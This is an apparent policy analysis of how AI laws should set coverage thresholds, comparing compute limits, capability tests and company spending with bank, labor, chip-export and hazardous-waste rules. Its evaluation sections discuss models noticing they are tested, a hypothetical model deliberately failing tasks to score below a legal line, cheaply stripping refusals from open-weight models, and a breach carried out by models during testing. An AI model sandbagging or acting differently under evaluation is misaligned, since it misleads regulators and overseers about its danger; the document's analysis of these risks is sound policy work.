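After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter supervision of every bank with at least $50 billion in assets. These banks had to pass stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession, and hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover heavy withdrawals. Smaller banks complained that the rules suited only Wall Street banks. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide what to require of banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed chose lighter requirements for most of them.

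Silicon Valley Bank passed $50 billion in assets in 2017. It had $71 billion at the end of 2019 and about $211 billion two years later, as technology companies deposited money they had raised from investors. The bank put much of this into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion. The next day regulators closed the bank, which had about $209 billion in assets.

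The bank came under the Fed's rules for larger banks in 2021, only after its average assets over four quarters had passed $100 billion. Further delays followed, and its first stress test under the Fed's program was not due until 2024. The threshold worked as intended, but the bank grew so fast that the resulting duty came too late. Drafters of rules for gradual change therefore need to consider how long a duty takes to begin, as well as when the threshold is reached.

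In a review published seven weeks after the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's directors and managers, its own supervisors and the lighter rules. The directors and managers had failed to manage their risks. The supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become and had done too little about the problems they found. The Fed acknowledged that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", but concluded that they would probably have made the bank more resilient, according to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). The Fed estimated that the bank would have fallen about 9 per cent short of the old requirement for easily sold assets in December 2022, which might have forced it to act sooner.

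Critics dispute how much the threshold change mattered. The American Action Forum, in *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, accepted the findings about managers and supervisors but thought inflation and the Fed's own interest rate rises were a better explanation than the 2018 law. The law firm Davis Polk pointed out that the Fed's inspector general, in a separate report, did not blame the lighter rules for weaker supervision, except during the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion.

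That exception seems about right. Between $50 billion and $100 billion, the 2018 law removed the stricter rules that would otherwise have applied while the bank was growing. Above $100 billion, the Fed had the power to impose them and chose not to. Congress left that decision to the Fed, so it is hard to blame the $250 billion threshold for it. The case is better evidence that a discretionary power below a fixed threshold offers little protection if the regulator decides in advance to use it lightly for a whole class of firms.

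Size was also a poor proxy for the danger at this bank. More than 90 per cent of its deposits were above the deposit insurance limit, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. After the bank failed, the government guaranteed every deposit, saying the wider banking system was at risk. Yet it had not automatically supervised the bank as one whose failure could endanger that system. Supervisors of the very largest banks use scores that include other factors as well as size.

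Bank supervisors had one advantage that AI regulators lack. They already knew that Silicon Valley Bank existed and how big it was, because a bank needs a license to take deposits and must regularly report its assets.

### Firms that stop just below a threshold

Silicon Valley Bank grew straight through its thresholds. Many firms stop instead, and French labor law provides some of the clearest evidence.

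When a French firm reached 50 employees, it had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and follow a more demanding procedure for large layoffs. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. Without such rules, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases.

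Researchers used the size of the bulge to estimate what the rules cost. A firm that would be most profitable with 55 employees gives up profit by staying at 49, so it will do this only if the rules would cost it more. From the profit these firms gave up, the researchers estimated that the rules cost about as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labor. They put the total loss at 3.4 per cent of French GDP, but this depends on an assumption about how far wages can adjust, and the bulge itself is much firmer evidence. Firms reported these headcounts in their own tax filings, so some of those at 49 may have undercounted their staff rather than stopped hiring.

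A fairly small cost was therefore enough to change how firms behaved, or at least what they reported. The researchers could detect this because they had the size of nearly every firm in the country. Without the firms far from the threshold, they could not have known what a normal distribution looked like.

### Speed limits for computers and chips

Export controls on computers show both problems at once, with officials repeatedly changing their numbers and manufacturers designing products to fit under them.

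In the 1990s the United States measured a computer's power in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters needed a license to send computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia. In January 1996 the government raised the basic limit from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS, according to Senate testimony by Johnson (2000) of the General Accounting Office. The limit for countries such as Russia and China reached 28,000 in August 2000 and 85,000 in January 2001. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) counted the January change as the president's sixth revision. In January 2002 the limit was 190,000, nearly seven times the August 2000 level.

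The government usually raised the threshold because ordinary computers had become faster, and a control on something any country can buy elsewhere achieves little. But wide availability does not make a computer harmless. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the government had not adequately justified raising the threshold to 190,000. Its justification focused on how widely available such computers were and left out other relevant issues.

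Eventually the unit also became outdated. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report, recorded industry complaints that MTOPS no longer reflected how computers worked. In December 2005 the countries that coordinate these controls agreed to replace it with a formula that counts weighted trillions of floating-point operations per second.

The current limits on AI chips began in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China. A chip needed a license only if it could perform at least 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Officials included the data-exchange threshold because training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together.

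Nvidia's main AI chip, the A100, reached both limits. Within months the company was selling a version for China, the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. Its computing speed was unchanged. Nvidia said that the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit, Verdict reported. The H800, a similar version of the newer H100, followed. Nvidia had good reason to redesign its chips, because before the restrictions it had expected $400 million in sales from China in a single quarter (Fortune, 2023).

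None of this was illegal. A company can use a precise rule to learn what it may sell, and also to design a product that the rule does not cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), acknowledged that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones.

In October 2023 the bureau changed what it measured. It dropped the limit on data exchange, the one Nvidia had designed around, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains. It kept a speed limit, now called total processing performance, or TPP:

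TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

The new limit for chips sold for data centers was a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, which a chip reaches at 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. The A800 was as fast as the A100, at about 624 trillion operations a second, so its TPP was about 4,990 and it now needed a license.

Buyers could easily have avoided a limit on speed alone by combining two chips with a TPP of 2,400 each. The bureau therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip that is fast for its size now needs a license at a lower speed. The effect on four made-up data center chips is as follows.

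| TPP | Area | Density | To sell it to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | 800 mm² | 6.0 | License, usually refused |
| 2,400 | 400 mm² | 6.0 | License, usually refused |
| 2,400 | 800 mm² | 3.0 | Advance notice to the bureau, which may object |
| 2,300 | 800 mm² | 2.9 | No restriction |

The second chip is the first cut in half, so its performance for its size is the same and the density rule covers it. To avoid the rule, a designer has to make the chip slower for its size, which takes more silicon per unit of computing.

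Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) interpreted the new rule as a warning to chip designers against making special versions for China, because "The rules will catch up." Nvidia still made another, the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, almost exactly matching the last row of the table. The H20 was much slower than an H100 at training, but it could read its memory faster, which matters most for inference, when a finished model is answering questions. The 2023 limits were based on what training needed, just as inference was becoming more important. The government began requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to let sales resume that summer.

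In January 2026 the bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell some much faster chips to China. It now considers applications case by case if the chips' TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register, 2026). That includes Nvidia's H200, whose TPP of about 15,800 is more than three times the 2023 limit. Chips above the 2023 limit still need a license, but applications for those below the new limits now have a realistic chance. Sales of a given chip to China cannot exceed half of its sales in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm its speed. No AI law requires a comparable independent check of a developer's count of training operations.

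The latest change concerns chips that never enter China. Since 2009 the bureau had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore use thousands of them in a data center abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows that the data center will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, counted across all the data centers an operator has linked, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for most sales of advanced chips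 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

A combined TPP of 12 million is about 760 H200s. At 40 per cent of their top speed, these would need just over a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26, so the threshold is well below the scale of frontier training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites concerns about both training and running advanced models. Chips used for either count toward the total, although the rule exempts commercial recommendation systems. A threshold on computing capacity therefore covers inference, which the frontier AI laws leave out.

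Adding up linked data centers closes the gap left by a limit on individual chips but creates a new one, because a Chinese developer might rent slightly less than the threshold from each of several unrelated operators. Splitting the computing power this way would make it harder to train one large model, because chips in separate data centers exchange data slowly, but it would matter much less for running many copies of a finished model. The rule is only weeks old, and there is no evidence yet of anyone doing this.

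### Which failures apply to training compute

**The proxy tracks the risk less well over time.** Of the four problems, this is the most serious for training compute, because the same number of training operations produces a more capable model each year. Tonnage is a crude measure, but it can stay useful for a long time because a tonne of a given poison is as dangerous now as when REACH became law. Computer speed limits did not have quite this problem either. Officials raised them mostly because fast computers had become common, and a given MTOPS figure still described roughly the same amount of computing.

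**Firms stay below the threshold.** They do this more often when the duty is expensive and when they can easily replace whatever the law counts. Nvidia stood to lose a large market and could keep most of a chip's value while reducing one specification. An AI developer can replace some training compute with distillation or longer inference, but SB 53 gives it little reason to do so, because a transparency report costs very little compared with a training run of more than $100 million. The incentive would be stronger under a law with heavier duties, such as the independent evaluations that Anthropic has proposed at 10^25. Avoidance would probably go unnoticed, because most leading AI companies keep their training compute secret, so nobody can check for clustering just below the threshold as they could with the French data. Anthropic's models below 10^26 are not evidence of avoidance, since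 the company probably has larger models that keep it covered.

**Harm adds up across small actors.** This is only partly true of AI. Every ton of carbon dioxide adds to the same total, and 20 small imports of a chemical can pollute the same river, but the catastrophes that SB 53 describes are single incidents, which one model could cause. The probabilities of such incidents still add up. If 100 models below the threshold each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is about 1 in 100. The Clean Air Act could leave out small sources without missing much pollution because a few large plants produced most of the emissions. There is no good evidence that AI risk will stay concentrated in the same way, and cheap copies of frontier models are a reason to doubt it.

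**Outdated thresholds can stay in law for years.** All three American state laws write 10^26 into the statute, so an agency that tries to correct the number through interpretation could lose in court, as EPA did. EPA had to act because its threshold covered far too much, and it could not have issued 6 million permits. AI regulators are unlikely to face the same problem, since they could cope with 200 sets of reports even if 200 models exceed 10^26 by 2030. But a compute threshold that covers too little produces no backlog of applications and no complaints from the developers it misses, so a legislature could leave it in place for years. California at least requires its Department of Technology to make a recommendation about the threshold every year.

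## Capability evaluations as a trigger

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, which is a more direct measure of danger than the number of operations used to train it. A model that can break into well-defended computer systems is a risk however little compute went into it, so a trigger based on tests can cover the efficient and distilled models that a compute threshold misses. But methods for testing capabilities are much less settled than methods for counting training operations. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that AI evaluation lacked a rigorous science, and somebody has to make several choices before a test result can trigger a legal duty.

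### From test to duty

An evaluation starts with choosing which dangerous ability to test, such as hacking, and what level of it should cause concern. Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation, and score the results. Finally, somebody decides whether the model has reached that level. If it has, the duty applies.

Companies worked out this sequence before legislatures did. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, tied capability levels to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes such company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. OpenAI went through every step under its own version, the Preparedness Framework, with a model called Astra in the summer of 2026. The EU AI Act's definition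 of "high-impact capabilities" covers the same steps more loosely.

| Step | OpenAI's framework, applied to Astra | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the ability | Finding and exploiting software flaws | General capability, with no single ability named |
| Set the level | "Critical": the model can attack many well-protected systems through previously unknown flaws, without a person guiding each step | As capable as the most advanced general-purpose models, or more so |
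| Draw out the best performance | Give the model the right tools and access | Left to the evaluator |
| Score it | Internal tests and expert assessment | Suitable technical methods, including benchmarks |
| Decide | OpenAI | The developer first, then the European Commission |
| Apply the duty | Stronger safeguards | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |

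On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused some internal activities, tightened security and expanded its tests, according to ANI's *OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level.

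OpenAI defined the capability level, ran the tests, judged the results and chose the safeguards. In mid-August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also rewriting the framework, and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent in computing overhead. A duty that expensive gives a company a reason to interpret an unclear result in its own favor. OpenAI did not do so here, but legislators cannot count on that, and a statute would probably need to give someone else at least the decision on whether a model has reached the level.

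### Absolute and relative lines

OpenAI's Critical level is an absolute threshold, so it does not depend on what other models can do. The EU's definition is relative, because it compares a model with the best ones available. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, also sets a relative threshold, defining frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art".

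A relative line is attractive because nobody has to update it, and it suits a law aimed at the newest models. But if the law is aimed at a fixed danger, a relative line can miss dangerous models, because it rises as the whole field improves. Suppose that models become dangerous at 110 on some index of capability, that the best score rises by 15 points a year, and that the law covers any model that at least matches the best score of a year earlier. Once that earlier score passes 110, a model can be dangerous and still score too low to be covered.

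| January | Best score | Relative line | A model that scores 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 115 | 100 | Covered |
| 2028 | 130 | 115 | Not covered |
| 2029 | 145 | 130 | Not covered |

The model that scores 112 is as dangerous in 2029 as it was in 2027, but the law stops covering it because other models have improved. The regulator might also see that the law covers ten models every January and conclude that little has changed. But in 2027 some of those ten would be below the danger level, and in 2028 all ten would be above it, along with others that the law no longer covers.

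The EU's rebuttal procedure has the same weakness. As the Center for Data Innovation explains, a developer can escape the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. A model that only matches last year's best could qualify. The Commission might well reject the argument, but the definition gives it little to compare the model with except the current leaders.

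Thresholds defined relative to other models can also fail if progress stops. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. If a year passed without improvement, no model would qualify, though the existing ones would be just as dangerous as before. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown could leave very few systems in scope. They also point out that a general benchmark can miss a specialised system, such as one trained on biological data, that has a dangerous ability but scores poorly overall. One remedy they suggest is to set several thresholds and apply the rules to any system that meets at least one.

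An absolute threshold avoids these problems, but someone has to define the danger, and opinions about it change. According to Anthropic (2026), the company revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, and in May it rewrote its threshold for chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat better. A company can do this in weeks, but a legislature that puts such a definition into a statute may be stuck with its first attempt.

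### How many tasks settle the question

"Many well-protected systems" doesn't specify a number, so somebody has to choose a set of tasks and a pass mark to turn it into a test. The size of the set then matters a great deal.

Suppose a law applies to models with a success rate of at least 50 per cent on a certain kind of task, and a model solves 20 of 50 such tasks. Its score of 40 per cent is below the threshold, but another 50 tasks would have given a somewhat different score. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a standard measure of this uncertainty, runs from about 28 to 54 per cent, so the model's true success rate could be on either side of the threshold. If the model solves 200 of 500 tasks, its score is still 40 per cent, but the interval narrows to about 36 to 44 per cent, which is entirely below the threshold.

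For a line at 50 per cent, a score settles the question only if its distance from the line is greater than

0.98 ÷ √(number of tasks)

For a model that scores near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 tasks and 4.4 with 500. Showing that a model scoring 48 per cent is below a 50 per cent threshold would take about 2,400 tasks. Realistic tasks take a lot of work to write and check. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, for instance, used tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours.

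The formula is also valid only if the tasks are independent. Testers often enlarge a small set by writing variants of each task, and a model that solves one variant will probably solve the others. If a set of 500 tasks consists of 50 originals in ten versions each, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the set carries about as much information as 91 independent tasks. The interval around 40 per cent then runs from about 31 to just over 50 per cent, so the result no longer settles the question.

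### Who should bear the doubt

When the uncertainty interval around a test result includes the legal threshold, the law needs a rule for who bears the risk of error. The public bears it if the duty applies only when the test shows that the model is above the threshold. The developer bears it if the duty applies unless the test shows that the model is below the threshold.

| Number of tasks | Duty applies if the model is clearly above 50 per cent | Duty applies unless the model is clearly below 50 per cent |
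|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 or more solved | 19 or more solved |
| 500 | 272 or more solved | 229 or more solved |

The first rule rewards poor testing. A model with a true success rate of 55 per cent, which ought to be covered, has only about a one in eight chance of solving at least 32 of 50 tasks, so a developer can improve its chance of avoiding the duty by keeping the test short. Under the second rule, a harmless developer may be covered by chance. A model with a true rate of 40 per cent has about a two in three chance of solving at least 19 of 50 tasks. But its developer can fix this by paying for a longer test, since the model's chance of solving at least 229 of 500 is below 1 per cent. The developer also has the model and knows more about it than anyone else. For these reasons, doubt should usually count against the developer.

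Company policies have mostly taken this view. Under a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if its capabilities were far enough below the threshold or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic followed the same logic when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, similarly propose letting regulators provisionally place a system one tier higher until its developer supplies evidence of safety. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not a test has raised concern.

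Developers may become unable to prove that a new model is below a capability threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The company had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so this duty no longer depended on the threshold.

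If doubt counts against the developer and nobody can resolve it, the duty will in effect apply to every leading model. That is acceptable for better security, closer monitoring or a temporary pause, which a company can lift when the evidence improves. A permanent ban is much harder to defend on that basis, and the authority should have to show that the model is probably above the threshold. OpenAI roughly followed this division with Astra, taking temporary measures while the result was in doubt and settling the designation 25 days later.

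### How far to trust a test

Larger samples reduce random error, but a test can also be wrong in the same direction every time. Weak elicitation is one cause. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

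The number of attempts alone can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. A model that solves a task one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries, so it falls far below a 50 per cent threshold on one attempt but well above it on ten. Ten is the more realistic number for many kinds of hacking, because an attacker who loses nothing by failing will try again. A law that relies on a score therefore has to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget, or authorise an agency to do so.

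Testers also need time to study a model before its release. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some say they now have far less of it, while the cost of computing for tests has soared. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on testing frontier models at specialised non-profits and government institutes. Testing only before release may also be too late. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, happened while OpenAI was still testing the models that carried it out.

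Testers of open-weight models should remove the models' refusals before testing them. A released model that refuses every request for help with a weapon may score zero, but a copy without the refusals could score much higher. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200.

Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that models solve nearly all the tasks. A saturated benchmark can show that a model has reached the level of its hardest tasks, but not how far beyond that level the model is, so it cannot rule out a more serious ability. This problem is worse under a rule that requires the developer to prove a model is below the threshold, because the developer loses evidence it could have used to do so.

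The newest difficulty is that models suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs in one of the institute's tests. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the same figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model can notice a test and still do its best, so the results aren't necessarily wrong despite the 96 per cent figure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own audits, suspicion of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema reasonably complains that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior,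 or in which direction. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

These audits concern how a model chooses to behave, which is where its suspicion that it is being tested matters most. In a capability test, a model would have to hold back on purpose to distort the score, and a larger sample would then only make the wrong result look more certain. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of the tasks but deliberately fails a quarter of those. It scores 45 per cent, or 225 of 500, which is clearly below the 50 per cent line by the usual statistical tests. There is no good evidence yet that current models do this in dangerous-capability tests, but a score is weaker evidence of safety if the model suspects it is being tested.

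### Testing everyone to find out whom to test

A capability trigger also seems circular. The law applies only to models with a dangerous ability, but nobody knows which models have one until someone has tested them all.

The usual response to the cost of testing is to screen models first with a cheaper measure, such as the compute threshold that Heim and Koessler proposed. Toh and Jain rank three indicators from least to most accurate and expensive: training compute, benchmarks, and tests for specific dangers. As a hypothetical example, if developers release 1,000 models a year and a full set of danger tests costs $500,000 per model, testing all of them costs $500 million. If a standard benchmark costs $5,000 per model and only 40 models score high enough to need the full tests, the total falls to $25 million.

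The reply is mostly right about cost, but the trigger would now miss the models that the filter misses as well as those that the full tests miss. A compute filter would again miss distilled models. A benchmark filter would catch more of them, because it measures performance directly, but it would miss a specialised biology model with poor general scores. The law could require full tests for any model trained mainly on biological data, whatever its score.

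US hazardous-waste law takes a simpler approach by requiring any business that produces waste to determine whether it is hazardous. One ground is toxicity, and the federal test for it simulates liquid seeping through a landfill. A laboratory mixes at least 100 grams of the waste with 20 times its weight of a weak acid, tumbles the mixture for about 18 hours, filters it and measures what has dissolved. If the liquid contains at least 5 milligrams of lead per litre, the waste is hazardous, and strict rules on storage, transport and disposal apply.

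This is workable partly because many businesses never have to run the test. They can rely on what they know about their materials and processes, and must test only when that knowledge is not enough. An ordinary measurement of total lead can also make the full test unnecessary. The test uses 20 litres of liquid for each kilogram of solid waste, so a kilogram that contains less than 100 milligrams of lead cannot reach 5 milligrams per litre even if all the lead dissolves. Because of this arithmetic, screening by total lead, unlike a compute threshold, cannot miss anything the full test would catch.

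The Environmental Protection Agency also had a reason for the level it chose. It multiplied the drinking-water limit of the time, 0.05 milligrams per litre, by 100 to allow for dilution between the landfill and a well. The factor of 100 was a rough assumption, but anyone could see it and argue with it. Nobody can yet give a comparable reason why solving 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, rather than 30 or 70, marks the start of serious danger.

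Even this test could be manipulated. Some foundries mixed iron filings into waste sand that contained lead. The iron kept the lead from dissolving during the test, but the effect wore off after disposal, and the agency banned the practice. A developer could similarly train a model to do badly on a known set of tasks without removing the underlying ability, which is a good reason to keep some tasks secret.

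AI law could borrow the duty to find out. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to make and keep a written determination, but most could base it on what they already know. Someone who makes small changes to a weak open-weight model might need to write only a paragraph. A developer who skipped the determination would break the law even if the model turned out to be harmless.

### The two tests

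A capability trigger can cover unknown developers because it describes a model rather than a company, and it covers a cheap distilled model as readily as an expensive one. But someone has to run the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that developers took part in outside assessments voluntarily, and they knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. A government can test an open-weight model without asking the developer, but only once copies are in circulation. A capability trigger therefore fails the unknown-developer test unless the law adds a duty like the one for waste. Even then, like a compute threshold, it depends on unknown developers being honest.

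A capability trigger does better on the gradual-onset test, provided that the threshold is fixed and developers retest at regular intervals. A rising ability eventually crosses a fixed threshold, whether the gains come from more compute, better algorithms or longer inference. But each new model must be compared with the threshold rather than with the previous model, because on a 50-task test two models' scores have to differ by about 20 points before the difference is statistically clear. A developer's models could go from 30 to 70 per cent in eight steps of five points without any step counting as a significant change.

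The threshold also has to be low enough to leave time for safeguards. Anthropic's first policy tried to build in a margin, so that tests would give warning before a sixfold increase in effective training compute made a model dangerous. The company conceded in 2024 that its methods could not confidently predict such a margin. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company relied on a forecast instead. It declared that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A forecast can trigger a duty earlier than any test can, but outsiders have no test score to check it against.

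## Developer size and official designation

A legislature can base duties on the company itself rather than on a model's compute or capability test results. It can set a revenue or spending threshold, or let officials designate the companies they consider important enough. Accountants already measure revenue and spending, and a company's finances usually change more slowly than its models.

### California's revenue line

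SB 53 uses both kinds of condition. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, lists the increase among the changes that answered opponents' concerns.

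The text that AGORA reproduces gives the two groups quite different duties.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Added for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Report with each new model | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
| Safety framework | None required | Write, publish and follow one; review it yearly; justify material changes within 30 days |
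| Models used inside the company | Nothing regular | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nothing further |
| Staff who raise concerns | No retaliation | An anonymous internal channel |

The basic report therefore contains nothing about danger. A company with $490 million in revenue could release the most capable model in the world and publish little more than the model's languages and intended uses. The company would still have to report a critical incident, but only after discovering it.

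The revenue threshold also takes effect late. Suppose a start-up earns $40 million in 2026, releases a very popular model in February 2027 and earns $2 billion that year. It would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, about eleven months after the release. Silicon Valley Bank had a similar delay because the Federal Reserve averaged its assets over four quarters.

### The argument for regulating the company

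Under SB 53, a developer's revenue matters only if it has a model above the compute threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, proposes making the company itself the main trigger.

**Much of the risk comes from a company's activity as a whole.** A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Neither failure is a property of any model. Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one example, a company has a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with it. Both could pass under a rule that applies to each model separately.

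**Legal definitions of covered models go out of date.** In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below the bill's compute threshold. Counting compute is also getting harder. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the wasted part of a failed run counts when the developer restarts from a saved copy, whether every use of a model that keeps learning after release counts as training, and whether a more efficient successor designed by a covered model is covered too, even if it stays below the threshold. They could settle these questions, but states might answer them differently and would have to keep revising the answers.

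A trigger based on dangerous capabilities also gives developers a reason not to look for them. A company that already has duties because of its spending gains less by skipping a test.

**The biggest spenders are few and easy to identify.** Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. Legislators without technical training can follow a company's spending more easily than changes in how it trains models. A high spending threshold also exempts start-ups. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Including planned spending avoids the delay in SB 53's revenue test.

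They compare AI with banking and medicines. A medicine does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each one. A bank's product can become dangerous overnight because of something the bank does elsewhere, so regulators supervise the bank itself. A widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, since its developer keeps changing it and must keep defending it against new attacks.

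The first premise is convincing, but it supports company-wide duties more than a company-based trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a law could use one large model as the trigger and then regulate everything the developer does. SB 53 partly does this by requiring a large developer's framework to cover internal governance and the security of unreleased weights. The case for a spending trigger depends on the other two premises.

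Spending thresholds also become outdated as AI budgets grow. A fixed $1 billion threshold will cover more companies over time, including some well behind the frontier. This is easier to manage than an outdated compute threshold, because those companies will probably complain, while developers that fall below a compute threshold have no reason to.

Company-based duties also remove the need to decide what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a report for each new or "substantially modified" model, and developers change their models constantly. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered companies report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they have found in any of their systems, and also between those dates if they make a decision likely to add substantial risk.

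### Small companies and DeepSeek

Bommasani and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion three weeks earlier, advising California that generic company-level thresholds were "generally undesirable". They argued that small organisations, such as DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI looked small by some measures, such as number of employees. The thresholds could also cover a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

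The objection about headcount does not apply to Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger. Bommasani and colleagues warned against customary measures that ignore how the AI industry works, but this trigger uses spending on AI research, which is specific to that industry. It would cover a laboratory with 500 employees and a $3 billion research budget, but not a supermarket chain with a small AI team.

DeepSeek is a harder case, but as much for compute thresholds as for company ones. The company reported that V3, the model underlying R1, had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. The further training that produced R1 added comparatively little. A spending trigger might have had a better chance of covering DeepSeek. The company's widely quoted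 figure of under $6 million was for V3's final training run and left out earlier research and experiments, which a test of total research spending would include. Whether the full total came near $1 billion is not public.

Ball and Ramakrishnan answer the general objection about small developers without discussing DeepSeek. They accept that dangerous abilities might spread until models far behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and that regulating large companies might then be inadequate. They argue that such regulation would still be necessary, because the most advanced developers would create risks that others did not, and society would need to understand them. They admit they have no very good answer to the remaining risk. A second set of company rules might work if only a few smaller firms built such models. If many did, strict limits on possessing and using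 models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They therefore favor spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure.

That is a reasonable defense of regulating large developers, but the objection about coverage still stands. A $1 billion threshold would do little for a legislature worried mainly about a cheap model that helps with weapons.

### Naming firms one at a time

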